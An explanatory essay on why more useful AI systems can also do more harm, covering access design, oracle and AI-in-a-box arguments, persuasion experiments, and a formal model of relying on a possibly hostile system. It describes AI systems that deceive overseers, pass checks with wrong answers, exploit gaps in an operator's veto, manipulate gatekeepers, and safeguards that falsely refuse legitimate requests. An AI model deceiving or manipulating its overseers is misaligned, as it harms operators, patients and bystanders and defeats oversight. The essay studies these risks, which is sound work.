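# Why more useful AI systems can also do more harm, and what this means for who gets access

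## What benefits and harms are at issue, and for whom?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is useful when its answers change what people do for the better, but the same influence also makes it dangerous. Suppose that a hospital, a software firm and a criminal all put questions to the same model. The hospital asks which of two drugs suits a patient with failing kidneys. The software firm asks where an attacker could break into the free payment software that it builds on. The criminal, who can also download that software, asks the same question in the same words. A weak model would make little difference, because the doctors would rely on their usual references and neither the firm nor the criminal would find the flaw in the software. A strong model would help the doctors choose the better drug, but it would reveal the flaw both to the firm, which would repair it, and to the criminal, who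 would exploit it.

*Coupling* is this tendency of a system's usefulness and its potential for harm to rise together. An *operator* is a person or organisation that runs an AI system and acts on its answers. A *user* is anyone who sends requests to the system, inside or outside the organisation that runs it. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines is an operator and its doctors are users, while the criminal is a user of a system that someone else runs.

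The simplest system for studying coupling is an *oracle*, an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. An oracle can do good or harm only through a person who acts on its answers. Many of the systems in use in 2026 can also act by themselves, which adds new ways to cause harm.

### Usefulness as a difference

The usefulness of an answer is the improvement in what people do because of it. Write V(a) for how well things turn out after an action a. If a person would do a₀ without the answer and does a₁ with it, then

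usefulness = V(a₁) − V(a₀),

averaged over the occasions on which people ask. Say that doctors working from their references choose the right drug for 80 patients in 100, and for 92 with the model at hand. The usefulness is 12 better-treated patients. The other 80 do not count, and neither does a brilliant answer that nobody acts on. A wrong answer that the doctors trust makes the difference negative.

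The same subtraction applies to the thief, except that V is now the success of the theft. *Uplift* is how much better someone does at a task with the model than with the other means they have. If a free scanning tool would have found the flaw in an afternoon, the model gives the thief little uplift, even if its answer is detailed.

Benefits go mainly to those who use the systems and to the people they serve. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI already has useful applications in healthcare, scientific research and education. It also finds that uptake is very uneven. In some countries more than half of the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below a tenth. Harms, however, can reach people who have never used a chatbot, since the report describes AI-generated material being used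 in scams, fraud and blackmail.

### Four routes from an answer to harm

*Deception* starts with a *misaligned* system, which pursues aims other than those its operators intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the most skilled people across a wide range of mental work. It describes a system whose confident answers pass human checks even though the system knows, in a deliberately broad sense of the word, that they are wrong. The software firm might get a repair that closes one security hole and opens another. Such answers harm the operators first, because they act on them, and then their patients or customers.

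*Error* occurs when the system's best answer is wrong, with no bad intent from the user or the system. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Error harms largely the same people as deception, but it is easier to remedy because mistakes don't adapt to escape testing. Shah and colleagues therefore expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. But by "severe" they mean harm to humanity as a whole. A hospital counts harm to individual patients, and by that measure error may well cause the most harm.

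*Misuse* is harm that a person does with the help of a system that answers correctly and does not refuse. Better answers make the harm worse, and it falls on people who never asked the system anything, such as customers whose accounts a thief empties. Knowledge or an ability is *dual-use* if it serves both protection and attack, and an *information hazard* is a risk that arises because true information becomes known. In December 2026 two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and newer standards based on different mathematics do not share the weaknesses. Still, defenders can learn from the finding what to replace, and attackers can learn from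 it where to attack. Cruder misuse is already common enough to worry researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a steep rise in incidents, above all in cyberattacks and sexual abuse material, although Bengio and colleagues caution that systematic data on AI-generated scams, fraud and intimate imagery remain thin.

*Concentration of power* occurs when the operators themselves use an AI system to gain power over everyone else. The system gives correct answers and does what its operators want, but this harms rivals, citizens and sometimes the system's own users. If only one organisation can find the flaws in everybody's software, it can fix its own and keep quiet about the rest. The cryptography case is a slight example of this. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.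 They had a good reason, since defenders need time, but a small group now has unpublished knowledge about everybody's security.

Other authors classify the risks differently. Bengio and colleagues sort them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which puts deception and error roughly under one heading. Shah and colleagues use misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, though they do not present these four areas as exhaustive. Concentration of power does not fit cleanly into any of them. They define misuse as harm against the developer's intent, which excludes harm that a developer causes on purpose. Structural risks are harms that no change in one person's behaviour would have prevented, so harm caused by a single determined operator does not count.

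It helps to distinguish the routes to harm because a measure against one can make another more likely. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. They think a system could in principle be aligned without increasing the danger of misuse, but that many current techniques plausibly do increase it. For example, training a model not to give deceptive answers makes it more reliable both for the firm repairing its payment software and for the thief trying to break into it.

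### Potential for harm and expected harm

*Potential for harm* is the damage that a system's answers could do if someone turned them to the worst use they allow and nothing stood in the way. *Expected harm* weights each possible damage by its probability:

expected harm = Σ pᵢ × dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the damage in outcome i and pᵢ the chance of that outcome. The chances depend on the system's aims, on the users' aims and on the *safeguards*, which are measures that make a model refuse, or that block, certain requests or answers. Imagine that the payment flaw would let a thief take 10 million dollars, and that the chance of some thief getting it from the model within a year and using it is 1 in 100. The potential for harm is 10 million dollars and the expected harm is 100,000. A safeguard that stops nine such attempts in ten brings the expected harm down to 10,000. The potential stays at 10 million,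 which matters on the day someone finds a way around the safeguard.

Developers can test separately for a model's potential to do harm and the probability that it will. Shah and colleagues propose that evaluators first measure whether a model without protections is able to do severe harm. If it is not, developers need no further argument that it is safe. If it is, testers attack the protected model to see how hard the dangerous ability is to reach. Shah and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a good way to turn that difficulty into a figure for overall risk. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several companies' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards to make that harm less likely.

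A count of past harms measures neither the benefits of AI systems nor the harm they could do. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes actual harms ("AI incidents") from potential ones ("AI hazards") in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. If a harm is rare and very large, a short list of incidents is weak evidence of safety.

Much of the burden of safeguards falls on honest users. A *false refusal* is the refusal of a harmless or legitimate request, and the firm's security engineer is likely to encounter one because the engineer's question looks exactly like the thief's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the release's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure includes justified triggers, so the share of sessions with a false alarm can be no higher.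 Some safeguards reduce usefulness without preventing any harm, and an operator can drop them without adding risk. Once they are gone, the operator is on the *trade-off frontier*, the set of options in which an operator can get more benefit only by accepting more possible harm.

### What an access design can set

Operators choose among those options largely through an *access design*, the rules on who may use a system, what they may ask, what it may return and what it may touch. It has four settings:

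- **Who asks.** A developer can open a model to everyone or grant *vetted access*, which means use only by people or organisations whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The hospital would pass. The criminal, with luck, would not.
- **What they may ask.** A rule can shut out requests for ways to break into software, and it then shuts out the firm along with the thief.
- **What may come out.** The system could return repaired code without an explanation of the flaw, though a skilled reader can often work back from the repair to the hole.
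- **What the system may touch.** An oracle touches nothing. A hospital might let a model read patient records and forbid it to order drugs.

These settings address different routes to harm. Vetting users does nothing against a deceptive system, because such a system would mislead the hospital's own doctors. Preventing the system from acting in the world does little against misuse, because the thief can act on its output. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), on AI systems that carry out research, recommends controls on dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than restrictions on whole fields of science. It also warns against relying on any single safeguard, because people get around access controls, the programs that sort harmful from harmless requests make errors, and human reviewers may end up checking only as a formality.

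All four settings work only if the operator controls the machine the model runs on. When a developer releases a model with *open weights*, it publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter the model and the developer can no longer enforce any of the four settings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts such models 3 to 12 months behind the strongest closed ones, depending on the ability, and links them to many misuse incidents. If that gap holds, restricting a closed model delays the spread of an ability only by months.

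### The early history of the oracle idea

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle AI", according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on an online forum about reasoning and AI. The proposal was a safety measure for machines far more intelligent than people. Its advocates reasoned that a machine that only answered questions would need no goals, so nobody would have to work out how to give it safe ones.

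The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this reasoning early, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He pointed out that very few of the responses a machine could give are correct. To find them, the machine has to choose what information to gather, which problem-solving strategies to use and, if it is to become highly intelligent, how to improve its own code. Yudkowsky held that this search must be steered towards a narrow target, whether or not anyone calls that a goal, and that people overlook the steering because telling someone the time does not feel like wanting anything. A powerful search that isn't guided by human values may reach its target by unwelcome means. One of his examples is a universe filled with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions.

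Yudkowsky also rejected the obvious fixes for an oracle. A machine locked in a box can still talk to people, who can be manipulated. An order to affect the world only through answers is impossible to obey, since even a spinning hard drive moves the things around it. He did not deny that someone could build an oracle, but he argued that doing so would not avoid the hard problem of safe goals.

The step from steering to goals is the weaker part of this case, because a process that selects correct answers need not plan for anything beyond the answer. LessWrong's entry meets that objection partly by definition, since it does not count a question-answerer without goals as an AI. The point about the box is stronger, because advice affects the world through whoever follows it, whatever produced the advice. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post called advice the oracle's actuator, the part by which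 a machine acts on its surroundings, and already expressed the idea of coupling by adding that a machine with weaker actuators can do less for its owner. Another reader imagined someone asking even a well-meaning oracle how to take over the world, and getting an answer that worked.

Four years later, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discussed the subject in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Thinking inside the box*. They defined an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and they examined ways of controlling it, including physical confinement and checks on its accuracy. They also considered how a clever system could exploit the psychological weaknesses of the people questioning it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

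By late 2026, deciding who may ask a powerful AI system which questions has become a commercial decision. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) presents two versions of the same underlying model. One version is for everybody and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while the other is for organisations that apply and pass verification. Drawing on conversations with more than two dozen people, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that both companies also have far more powerful models they have not released, and that insiders are debating whether future models should ever be released outside the companies.

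## Why would more useful answers also be more dangerous?

An answer is useful only if it can change what someone does, so whoever chooses the answer influences that person's choice. For example, a model that can persuade a doctor not to prescribe the wrong drug can also persuade the doctor not to prescribe the right one. The doctor may not be able to tell good advice from bad, because they asked about something the usual references had not settled.

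How much is at stake depends on the range of actions that the answers can bring about. Let A be the set of actions that some possible answer would lead a person to take, together with a₀, what the person would do unaided. Then

largest possible gain = max V(a) − V(a₀),

largest possible loss = V(a₀) − min V(a),

where a ranges over A. A model that knows of a third drug adds an action to A. An extra action can't lower the maximum or raise the minimum, so neither the possible gain nor the possible loss ever shrinks as the range widens. The mathematics gives no more than that. If the third drug beats both of the others, the possible gain grows and the possible loss stays where it was. For both to grow, the wider range has to contain worse actions as well as better ones, and whether it does is a question about the world.

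When a thief misuses a model, the thief chooses the action and the model only adds to the options. The same formulas apply, with V standing for how things turn out for everyone the action affects.

### Scissors, clay and Alice

The classic statement of the argument is Yudkowsky's *Safe but useless* (2016), a short wiki entry on a criticism of proposed safety measures. Scissors only just sharp enough to cut paper can still hurt someone. Covering the blades with foam rubber prevents the injury but also stops the scissors from cutting paper. They might still cut clay, but Yudkowsky accepts that defence only from someone who can name something very useful that cutting clay achieves. His ideal of a perfectly safe and perfectly useless agent is a rock, and his AI equivalent of scissors that cut only clay is an oracle that may report only that a theorem is provable.

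In the scissors analogy, how much danger comes with a given level of usefulness depends on the design. Children's scissors have rounded tips, which prevent most stab wounds without making the scissors worse at cutting paper. Some danger remains, because the edge that cuts paper also cuts skin.

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument for machines far more intelligent than people. Suppose such a machine is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, and everyone hopes to get miraculous new technology through her. Alice will almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, and the machine can then act on the world through her. This would be true even if the machine couldn't talk its way past a suspicious gatekeeper, though Yudkowsky and Soares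 think it probably could. They argue that a machine buried in concrete is safe but useless, and that letting it affect the world to gain its benefits gives up that safety.

That last step is too quick. Opening a channel ends complete safety, but the danger depends largely on whether Alice can tell what she is building. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that verifying a superintelligence's invention would be like trying to understand a machine from an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick us. This is plausible for miraculous technology but much less so for a choice between two familiar drugs. They also accept that a machine that wanted good outcomes could work in principle, and their conclusion is about getting good results from a machine that doesn't want them.

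*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing the argument directly, because it measured how much the same adviser could help or mislead people. Participants answered ten quiz questions, each with two possible answers, while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the adviser was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. People working alone got 70.2% right. Honest advice from the model raised that by 12.2 percentage points and deceptive advice lowered it by 15.1, both larger effects than the 7.8-point change human advisers produced in each direction.

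The gains and losses were not equal, though. In a follow-up with somewhat different questions, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for wrong ones. Part of the gap may exist because someone who already gets three in four answers right has more room to fall than to rise. Participants who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and so had probably seen through it, followed its later advice less often (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). This distrust limits the harm, but it also makes people less likely to accept good answers afterwards.

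### A worked example with m plans

An invented example shows how the possible gain and loss grow with ability. Suppose that a system examines m random plans and names one, which the operator carries out. The value of each plan is equally likely to lie anywhere between −100 and +100, and doing nothing is worth 0. A more capable system examines more plans. If it is honest, it names the best one it has found, which is worth on average

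100(m − 1)/(m + 1).

That comes to 33 for two plans, 78 for eight and 94 for 32. A dishonest system names the worst plan, so the expected results are −33, −78 and −94, because the values are symmetric around zero.

Now let p be the probability that the system is honest. The expected value of using it is

p × best pick − (1 − p) × best pick = (2p − 1) × best pick.

At p = 0.9, increasing the number of plans the system examines from two to 32 raises the expected value from 27 to 75. At p = 0.4, the same change increases the expected loss from 7 to 19. At p = 0.5, the expected value is zero however many plans the system examines. Greater ability therefore makes the expected gain or loss larger, while the system's honesty determines which of the two it is. An operator who doesn't know p has to decide how far to rely on the system without knowing whether a stronger one would be better or worse.

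The symmetry depends on an operator who carries out anything. Let the operator recognise every plan worse than −10 and refuse it, which leaves things at 0. Assume too that a dishonest system knows this and names whichever plan will do the most harm after the veto. The average results are then:

| Plans examined | Honest, no veto | Dishonest, no veto | Honest, with veto | Dishonest, with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
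| 2 | 33 | −33 | 41 | 8 |
| 8 | 78 | −78 | 78 | −2 |
| 32 | 94 | −94 | 94 | −5 |

With only two plans, even the dishonest system does some good on average, because a quarter of the time both plans are beneficial and it has to name one of them. With 32 plans, the possible gain is close to 100, while the loss can never exceed 10. Without the veto, the operator needs a system that is more likely honest than not, but with it, about a 5% chance of being honest is enough to break even. The operator must be able to recognise a bad plan but need not be able to find a good one, which is realistic for many tasks. Greater usefulness still brings slightly more danger, since the dishonest system's damage rises from 2 to 5 as it finds more plans that only just pass.

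A veto protects the person who holds it. If the operator is a thief and the plans are ways to empty other people's accounts, the thief will carry out a plan that costs the account holders 90, and the account holders cannot veto it.

### What tightens the coupling

In the example, a system that searches more widely finds both better and worse plans. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Nielsen (2026) gives a reason to expect the same of knowledge in general. Someone who learns to control a system well enough to improve it can very often use the same control to make it worse. For example, many gene therapies use modified viruses to deliver a working gene. Their designers need viruses that infect human cells and evade the immune system, and so would someone planning a pandemic. Nielsen concludes that a deep enough understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". In an earlier talk, *ASI existential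 risk* (2025), he made the same point about systems built to seek the truth, which he expects to find dangerous truths alongside helpful ones. His example is quantum mechanics, which contributed to semiconductors and modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons.

Useful knowledge is very often dangerous too, but not always. The discovery that doctors should wash their hands saved many patients and is of very little use to a poisoner. The nuclear case also shows that expected harm can be much lower than potential harm. Nielsen reports that Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb, and that at least two people later worked out plausible do-it-yourself designs. Nobody is known to have built one, perhaps because the uranium or plutonium is so hard to get. Broader knowledge makes more actions possible, but people still need materials,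 money and skill to carry them out.

An AI system that understands people can give them more useful advice, but it can also mislead them more easily. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay for AI safety researchers, imagines a system that designs a city's public transport and produces test designs that look excellent. If the system knows nothing about people, that is good evidence that the designs are excellent. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have produced designs that only look good to an inspector, much as a pupil who practises on old exam papers can score well without knowing the subject. The operator then learns less from the inspection, because the system has already taken the inspector's judgement into account. The essay adds that a system with accurate models of people is close in design to one that manipulates them.

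Knowledge of people would let a dishonest system do more, but it has no fixed effect on whether a system is dishonest. A program that predicts which patients will stop taking their pills contains knowledge that a fraudster could use, but no part of it is designed to commit fraud. Removing such knowledge would also make a system less useful. *Thoughts on Human Models* concedes that it is hard to put a system to good use if it has no information about what people want, and even a transport system is built for people. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, another wiki entry, proposes a compromise in which developers prevent an AI from modelling minds in more than approved detail. According to the entry, such an AI could still achieve important things with materials and machines, although its builders would still have to solve most of the other safety problems.

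The operator also cannot judge some answers. In the worked example, suppose that the veto misses one bad plan in ten, at random, and that a dishonest system can tell which ones will get through. The average damage then rises from 2 to 19 with eight plans, and from 5 to 52 with 32 plans. The increase is larger with 32 because a wider search is more likely to find a disastrous plan that the operator would approve. An honest system gains nothing from these misses. A fixed standard of checking therefore protects less as the system improves.

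People appear to be poor judges of claims made in a live conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all safeguards removed. When the model argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points, and the difference in size could be due to chance. About a quarter of the checkable claims it made for the theories were false, yet participants rated its arguments for the theories stronger than its arguments against them. Costello and colleagues attribute the result to people's inability to check facts while they are talking. Participants could still take in corrections that were supplied to them. After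 a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief dropped below where it had started.

### What the argument leaves open

Under this argument, possible benefit and possible harm come from the same source, but they need not be equal. They are equal in the worked example only because the plans' values are symmetric around zero. If the values ran from −100 to +20, the best of many plans would be worth nearly 20 and the worst nearly −100.

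A model can also be designed to argue against these theories more effectively than it promotes them. Costello and colleagues repeated their experiment with the ordinary GPT-4o, which raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. When they told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. In some conversations it argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. In others it had weaker material, though it could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 moved people strongly in both directions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly went against the instruction to promote the theories and lowered belief by 14.0 points. A truthfulness instruction protects only against people who can't remove it, and an operator who wants to mislead the public will leave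 it out.

Expected harm doesn't have to rise with ability either. In the worked example without a veto, a system that examines eight plans and is honest with probability 0.9 contributes an expected harm of 0.1 × 78, or about 8. If its successor examines 32 plans and is honest with probability 0.99, the expected harm is 0.01 × 94, or about 1. That is almost nine-tenths lower, even though the possible harm is a fifth higher. If the probability of honesty had instead dropped to 0.8, expected harm would have more than doubled. Only evidence about real systems can settle whether honesty rises or falls with ability, because the argument for coupling doesn't address it.

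People who accept the coupling can therefore draw opposite conclusions from it. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, observes that nearly every story in which AI wipes out humanity assumes a system of extraordinary ability, and that such a system could benefit people just as much. In a later comment on the essay, he wrote that the usefulness of general AI agents "is precisely what makes them risky". Yet he wants AI development to go faster, because he thinks extinction is very unlikely and delay would be very harmful. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. His case depends on his estimates of the risk and of what delay would achieve, so someone with higher estimates could agree with him about the coupling and still call for a pause.

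### The reply that narrow or checkable answers escape

The most promising way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to rely on AI systems with narrower abilities. Guy Raveh, one of Barnett's readers, suggested speeding up specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, while slowing down general language models. A protein-folding tool doesn't produce opinions that could influence people, and laboratories can test its predictions.

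Barnett replied that AlphaFold will do much less for human welfare than general agents that can substitute for workers in many jobs. Medical progress needs whole industries around each discovery. He argued that more research money in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners depended on large helium-liquefying plants that research alone would not have built. According to *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, an article in the online publication Transformer, problems at the level of single molecules are the easiest for models like AlphaFold but the furthest removed from the diseases that AI companies need to cure. A few diseases, such as sickle cell anaemia, are exceptions because they are caused by one faulty molecule. Narrow tools are still useful, but choosing them over general agents means giving up some of the possible benefits.

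Anyone who makes this reply therefore has to prove two things about the same task. The restricted answers must still be worth having, which is Yudkowsky's demand for a good use of clay, and the restriction must limit harm for outsiders as well as the operator. If the restriction relies on checking, then checking an answer has to be easier than finding one, even when the system picks its answers to pass the check.

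How hard it is to prove that a model is both useful and safe depends on what we want it to do. *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that no output people can check is powerful enough to save the world. A hospital needs far less from a model, and can let it choose only between two drugs that the doctors already consider acceptable. An honest model then still gets the better drug to 12 more patients in 100, and a deceptive one can at worst give every patient the second-best. But under this restriction, the model can't suggest a third drug that none of the doctors had thought of.

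## How far should operators rely on a system whose aims they do not know?

A hospital that can't tell whether its AI system is honest can still decide how many patients the system's answers will affect. *Friend or Foe* (2025), by the economists Fudenberg and Liang, models this decision formally. As in the example with m plans, the operator weighs the gains from a friendly system against the damage from a hostile one, but in this model the operator can also choose what information the system receives.

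The hospital has to decide which patients should get a risky treatment, such as cardiac ablation for an irregular heartbeat. It knows from its records what share of patients the treatment helps, but not which ones. Attributes such as the timing of the attacks or the patient's diet might help identify them, and the hospital chooses which attributes to show the system. The system then reports how those attributes relate to the need for treatment. The hospital treats every group of patients in which, according to the report, at least half need the treatment.

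A correct treatment scores +1, a wrong one −1 and no treatment 0, and the final score is the average over all patients. An aligned system reports the truth, while a hostile one has the same information but reports whatever will lead to the lowest score. Its report must still match what the hospital knows, which is how many patients need treatment overall and how many have each attribute. The hospital could therefore detect a false claim that everyone needs treatment, but it may not detect a false claim about which patients need it.

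In the best case, the system is aligned and the attributes identify the right patients as well as the numbers allow. In the worst case, the system is hostile and the attributes happen to be the ones with which it can do most damage. The hospital wants to maximise

α × worst-case score + (1 − α) × best-case score,

where α is the weight it puts on the worst case. Roughly speaking, α is the probability that the system is hostile.

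### If 30% of patients need treatment

Without the system, the hospital would treat nobody and score 0, because treating everybody would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Now suppose the hospital shows the system a single attribute, which 10% of patients have. An aligned system may be able to report truthfully that all of these patients need treatment, which raises the score by 0.1. A hostile system can report the same when none of them do, which lowers the score by 0.1. It can't get the other 90% treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them, or 45% of all patients, need treatment, and the hospital knows that only 30% of all patients do.

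No report can lead the hospital to treat a group more than twice as large as the known share in need, so the limit here is 60% of patients. If the attribute marks a share q of patients, up to 30%, the worst and best scores are −q and q, and the hospital's objective is q(1 − 2α). This rises with q when α is below 1/2 and falls when α is above 1/2, so a hospital that chose based only on this objective would pick either 30% or nothing. The 10% attribute suits a hospital that refuses to risk more than ten wrong treatments per hundred patients, whatever the odds.

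If operators didn't compare the report with known averages, a hostile system could get treatment for all of the 70% of patients who don't need it. If α is the probability that the system is hostile, the expected value of relying on it would then be 0.3(1 − α) − 0.7α = 0.3 − α. Relying on it would be worthwhile only if α were below 0.3, rather than below 0.5 as with the comparison.

### If 40% of patients need treatment

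When 40% of patients need treatment, a report can lead the hospital to treat a group of up to 80% of patients, so a lie can do more harm. Suppose the hospital shows the system an attribute shared by exactly the 40% who need treatment. A hostile system reports that none of these patients need it and that two-thirds of the other 60% do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the records. The hospital treats the wrong 60% and scores −0.6, instead of the +0.4 it would have scored with an honest report.

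The hospital can prevent this by choosing a rarer attribute. If just under 20% of patients have it, the remaining group is just over 80% and too large for any report to get it treated. This limits both the good and the harm the system can do to 0.2. Fudenberg and Liang call this the hedge point, between trust and distrust. The last three columns of the table show the hospital's objective for three values of α.

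| Option | Share marked | Worst | Best | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Trust | 40% | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |

Trust is worth 0.4(1 − α) − 0.6α = 0.4 − α, and the hedge is worth 0.2(1 − α) − 0.2α = 0.2 − 0.4α. Trust is therefore better than the hedge when α is below 1/3, and the hedge is better than distrust when α is below 1/2. So the hospital should trust the system if α is below 1/3, hedge if α is between 1/3 and 1/2, and shut the system out if α is above 1/2.

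An attribute that marks 30% of patients is a worse compromise than tossing a coin between the hedge and trust. Out of every 100 patients, a hostile system could get the 70 unmarked ones treated, 10 who need it and 60 who don't, for a score of −0.5. The best case is 0.3. On average, the coin toss has the same best case and a worst case of only −0.4.

The hospital can trust the system with some groups of patients and hedge with others. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with one group in which 65% need treatment and another in which 52% do. By their formula, the hospital should start hedging in the 65% group once α reaches 1/8, but in the 52% group only at about 0.48. The hospital loses more by hedging in the 52% group because the system could then influence the treatment of only 4% of that group's patients. If α is above 1/2, the hospital doesn't use the system for either group.

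An operator who can't judge a system's answers can still limit how many decisions those answers affect. In Fudenberg and Liang's words, the designer can decide only "what fraction of the population the AI is allowed to influence". A software firm could likewise let a system rewrite only a small part of the firm's code.

The threshold of 1/2 assumes that a hostile system always comes with unlucky attributes and an aligned one with lucky (informative) ones. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Liang let alignment and luck vary independently, for cases in which fewer than a third of patients need treatment. Let β be the probability that the attributes are unlucky. The hospital gains only if the system is aligned and the attributes are lucky, and it loses only if the system is hostile and the attributes are unlucky. Relying on the system is then worthwhile if (1 − α)(1 − β) is greater than αβ, which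 simplifies to α < 1 − β. A hospital that puts the chance of unlucky attributes at 80% should exclude any system with more than a 20% chance of being hostile.

### Limiting what the system can learn

In the June 2026 version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang let the hospital fix how many patients to treat in each group, while the system chooses which ones. If 40% of patients need treatment and the hospital fixes the share treated at 40%, a hostile system can no longer get 60% treated. The worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4, the hedge point disappears, and the hospital should rely on the system whenever α is below 1/2. But limiting the numbers can't improve the trade-off further, because every unit of possible gain still comes with an equal possible loss.

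To do better, the hospital must limit how much the system's inputs can reveal. The September 2025 version already included such limits, and the June version makes them central. In its main example, 4/9 of patients need treatment and α is 5/8. With unrestricted inputs, treating 4/9 of the patients is worth −1/9, so the hospital would do better to ignore the system. Suppose instead that the inputs can identify patients who certainly need treatment, but can't identify any group in which fewer than a third do. If the hospital treats one patient in six, the best score is 1/6. In the worst case, a third of the treated patients still benefit, so the score is −1/18. The objective rises to 1/36, which makes the system worth using even though the worst case has more weight than the best.

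This helps most where the hospital's own records are least informative. Another example has three age groups, in which 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients need treatment. With the best input limits, Fudenberg and Liang's model implies that the hospital should stop relying on the system when α reaches about 0.90, 0.71 and 0.56 respectively.

These results assume that the hospital knows how much the inputs could reveal about the need for treatment, even though it doesn't know how the inputs relate to that need. This is hard to guarantee for a system valued mainly for finding patterns nobody has noticed. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to work out such limits from real data.

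### If a wrong treatment is far worse than a missed one

So far, a wrong treatment has done as much harm as a correct one does good. If it instead does c times as much harm, the hospital should treat a group only if the reported share in need is at least c/(c + 1). The June version also gives this rule. For example, if an unnecessary operation does nine times as much harm as a necessary one does good, the reported share must be at least 90%.

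In the September model, this higher bar stops the lie about the 60%. To get them treated, a hostile system would have to report that 54% of all patients need treatment, but the hospital knows that only 40% do. The lie fails whenever c is greater than 2, and the hospital then has no reason to hedge. But each wrong treatment now scores −9, so if the hospital trusts the system, the worst outcome is −3.6 and the best is 0.4. Relying on the system is worthwhile only if α is below 1/(c + 1), or 1/10. Input limits also help less. For a group in which 30% need treatment, they raise the threshold for α from 0.50 to about 0.71 when the stakes are equal, but only from 0.10 to about 0.14 when c is 9.

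If missing a patient who needs treatment is worse than treating one who doesn't, the probability of need required for treatment falls instead. Once it is below the share of patients who need treatment, the hospital treats everybody by default and uses the system to find patients who can safely go without.

### Systems that are neither friends nor enemies

Fudenberg and Liang consider only a system that is either perfectly aligned or perfectly hostile, and leave the cases in between to future work. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, similarly plan for the worst, which they defend as caution. They assume only that an operator can't rule out any answer from a misaligned system, not that the system is malicious.

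This caution can lead operators to reject a system worth using. The forum post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current systems misbehave mainly because they try to look successful, rather than because they have coherent hostile goals. Suppose that the hospital's system is either aligned or of this kind. To impress the hospital, the second kind always reports that the 40% attribute identifies exactly the patients in need, even though the attribute is unrelated to need. Of the 40% treated, 16 percentage points need treatment and 24 don't, so the score is −0.08, not −0.6. Trusting the system would then be worthwhile unless the chance of getting the second kind were above 5/6. The threshold of 1/2 therefore suits operators who fear sabotage, but it is too strict for those who mainly fear exaggeration.

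In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) analyse partial misalignment, as when a client lets a financial adviser make investments despite disliking the fees. They prove that an operator should hand over every kind of decision only to a system with nearly the same aims. More precisely, the system would have to rank possible actions exactly as the operator would after learning what the system believed and wanted. An operator who hands over only certain kinds of decision can accept a much less aligned system if it is accurate enough or can do things the operator can't.

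### When there are more than two possible answers

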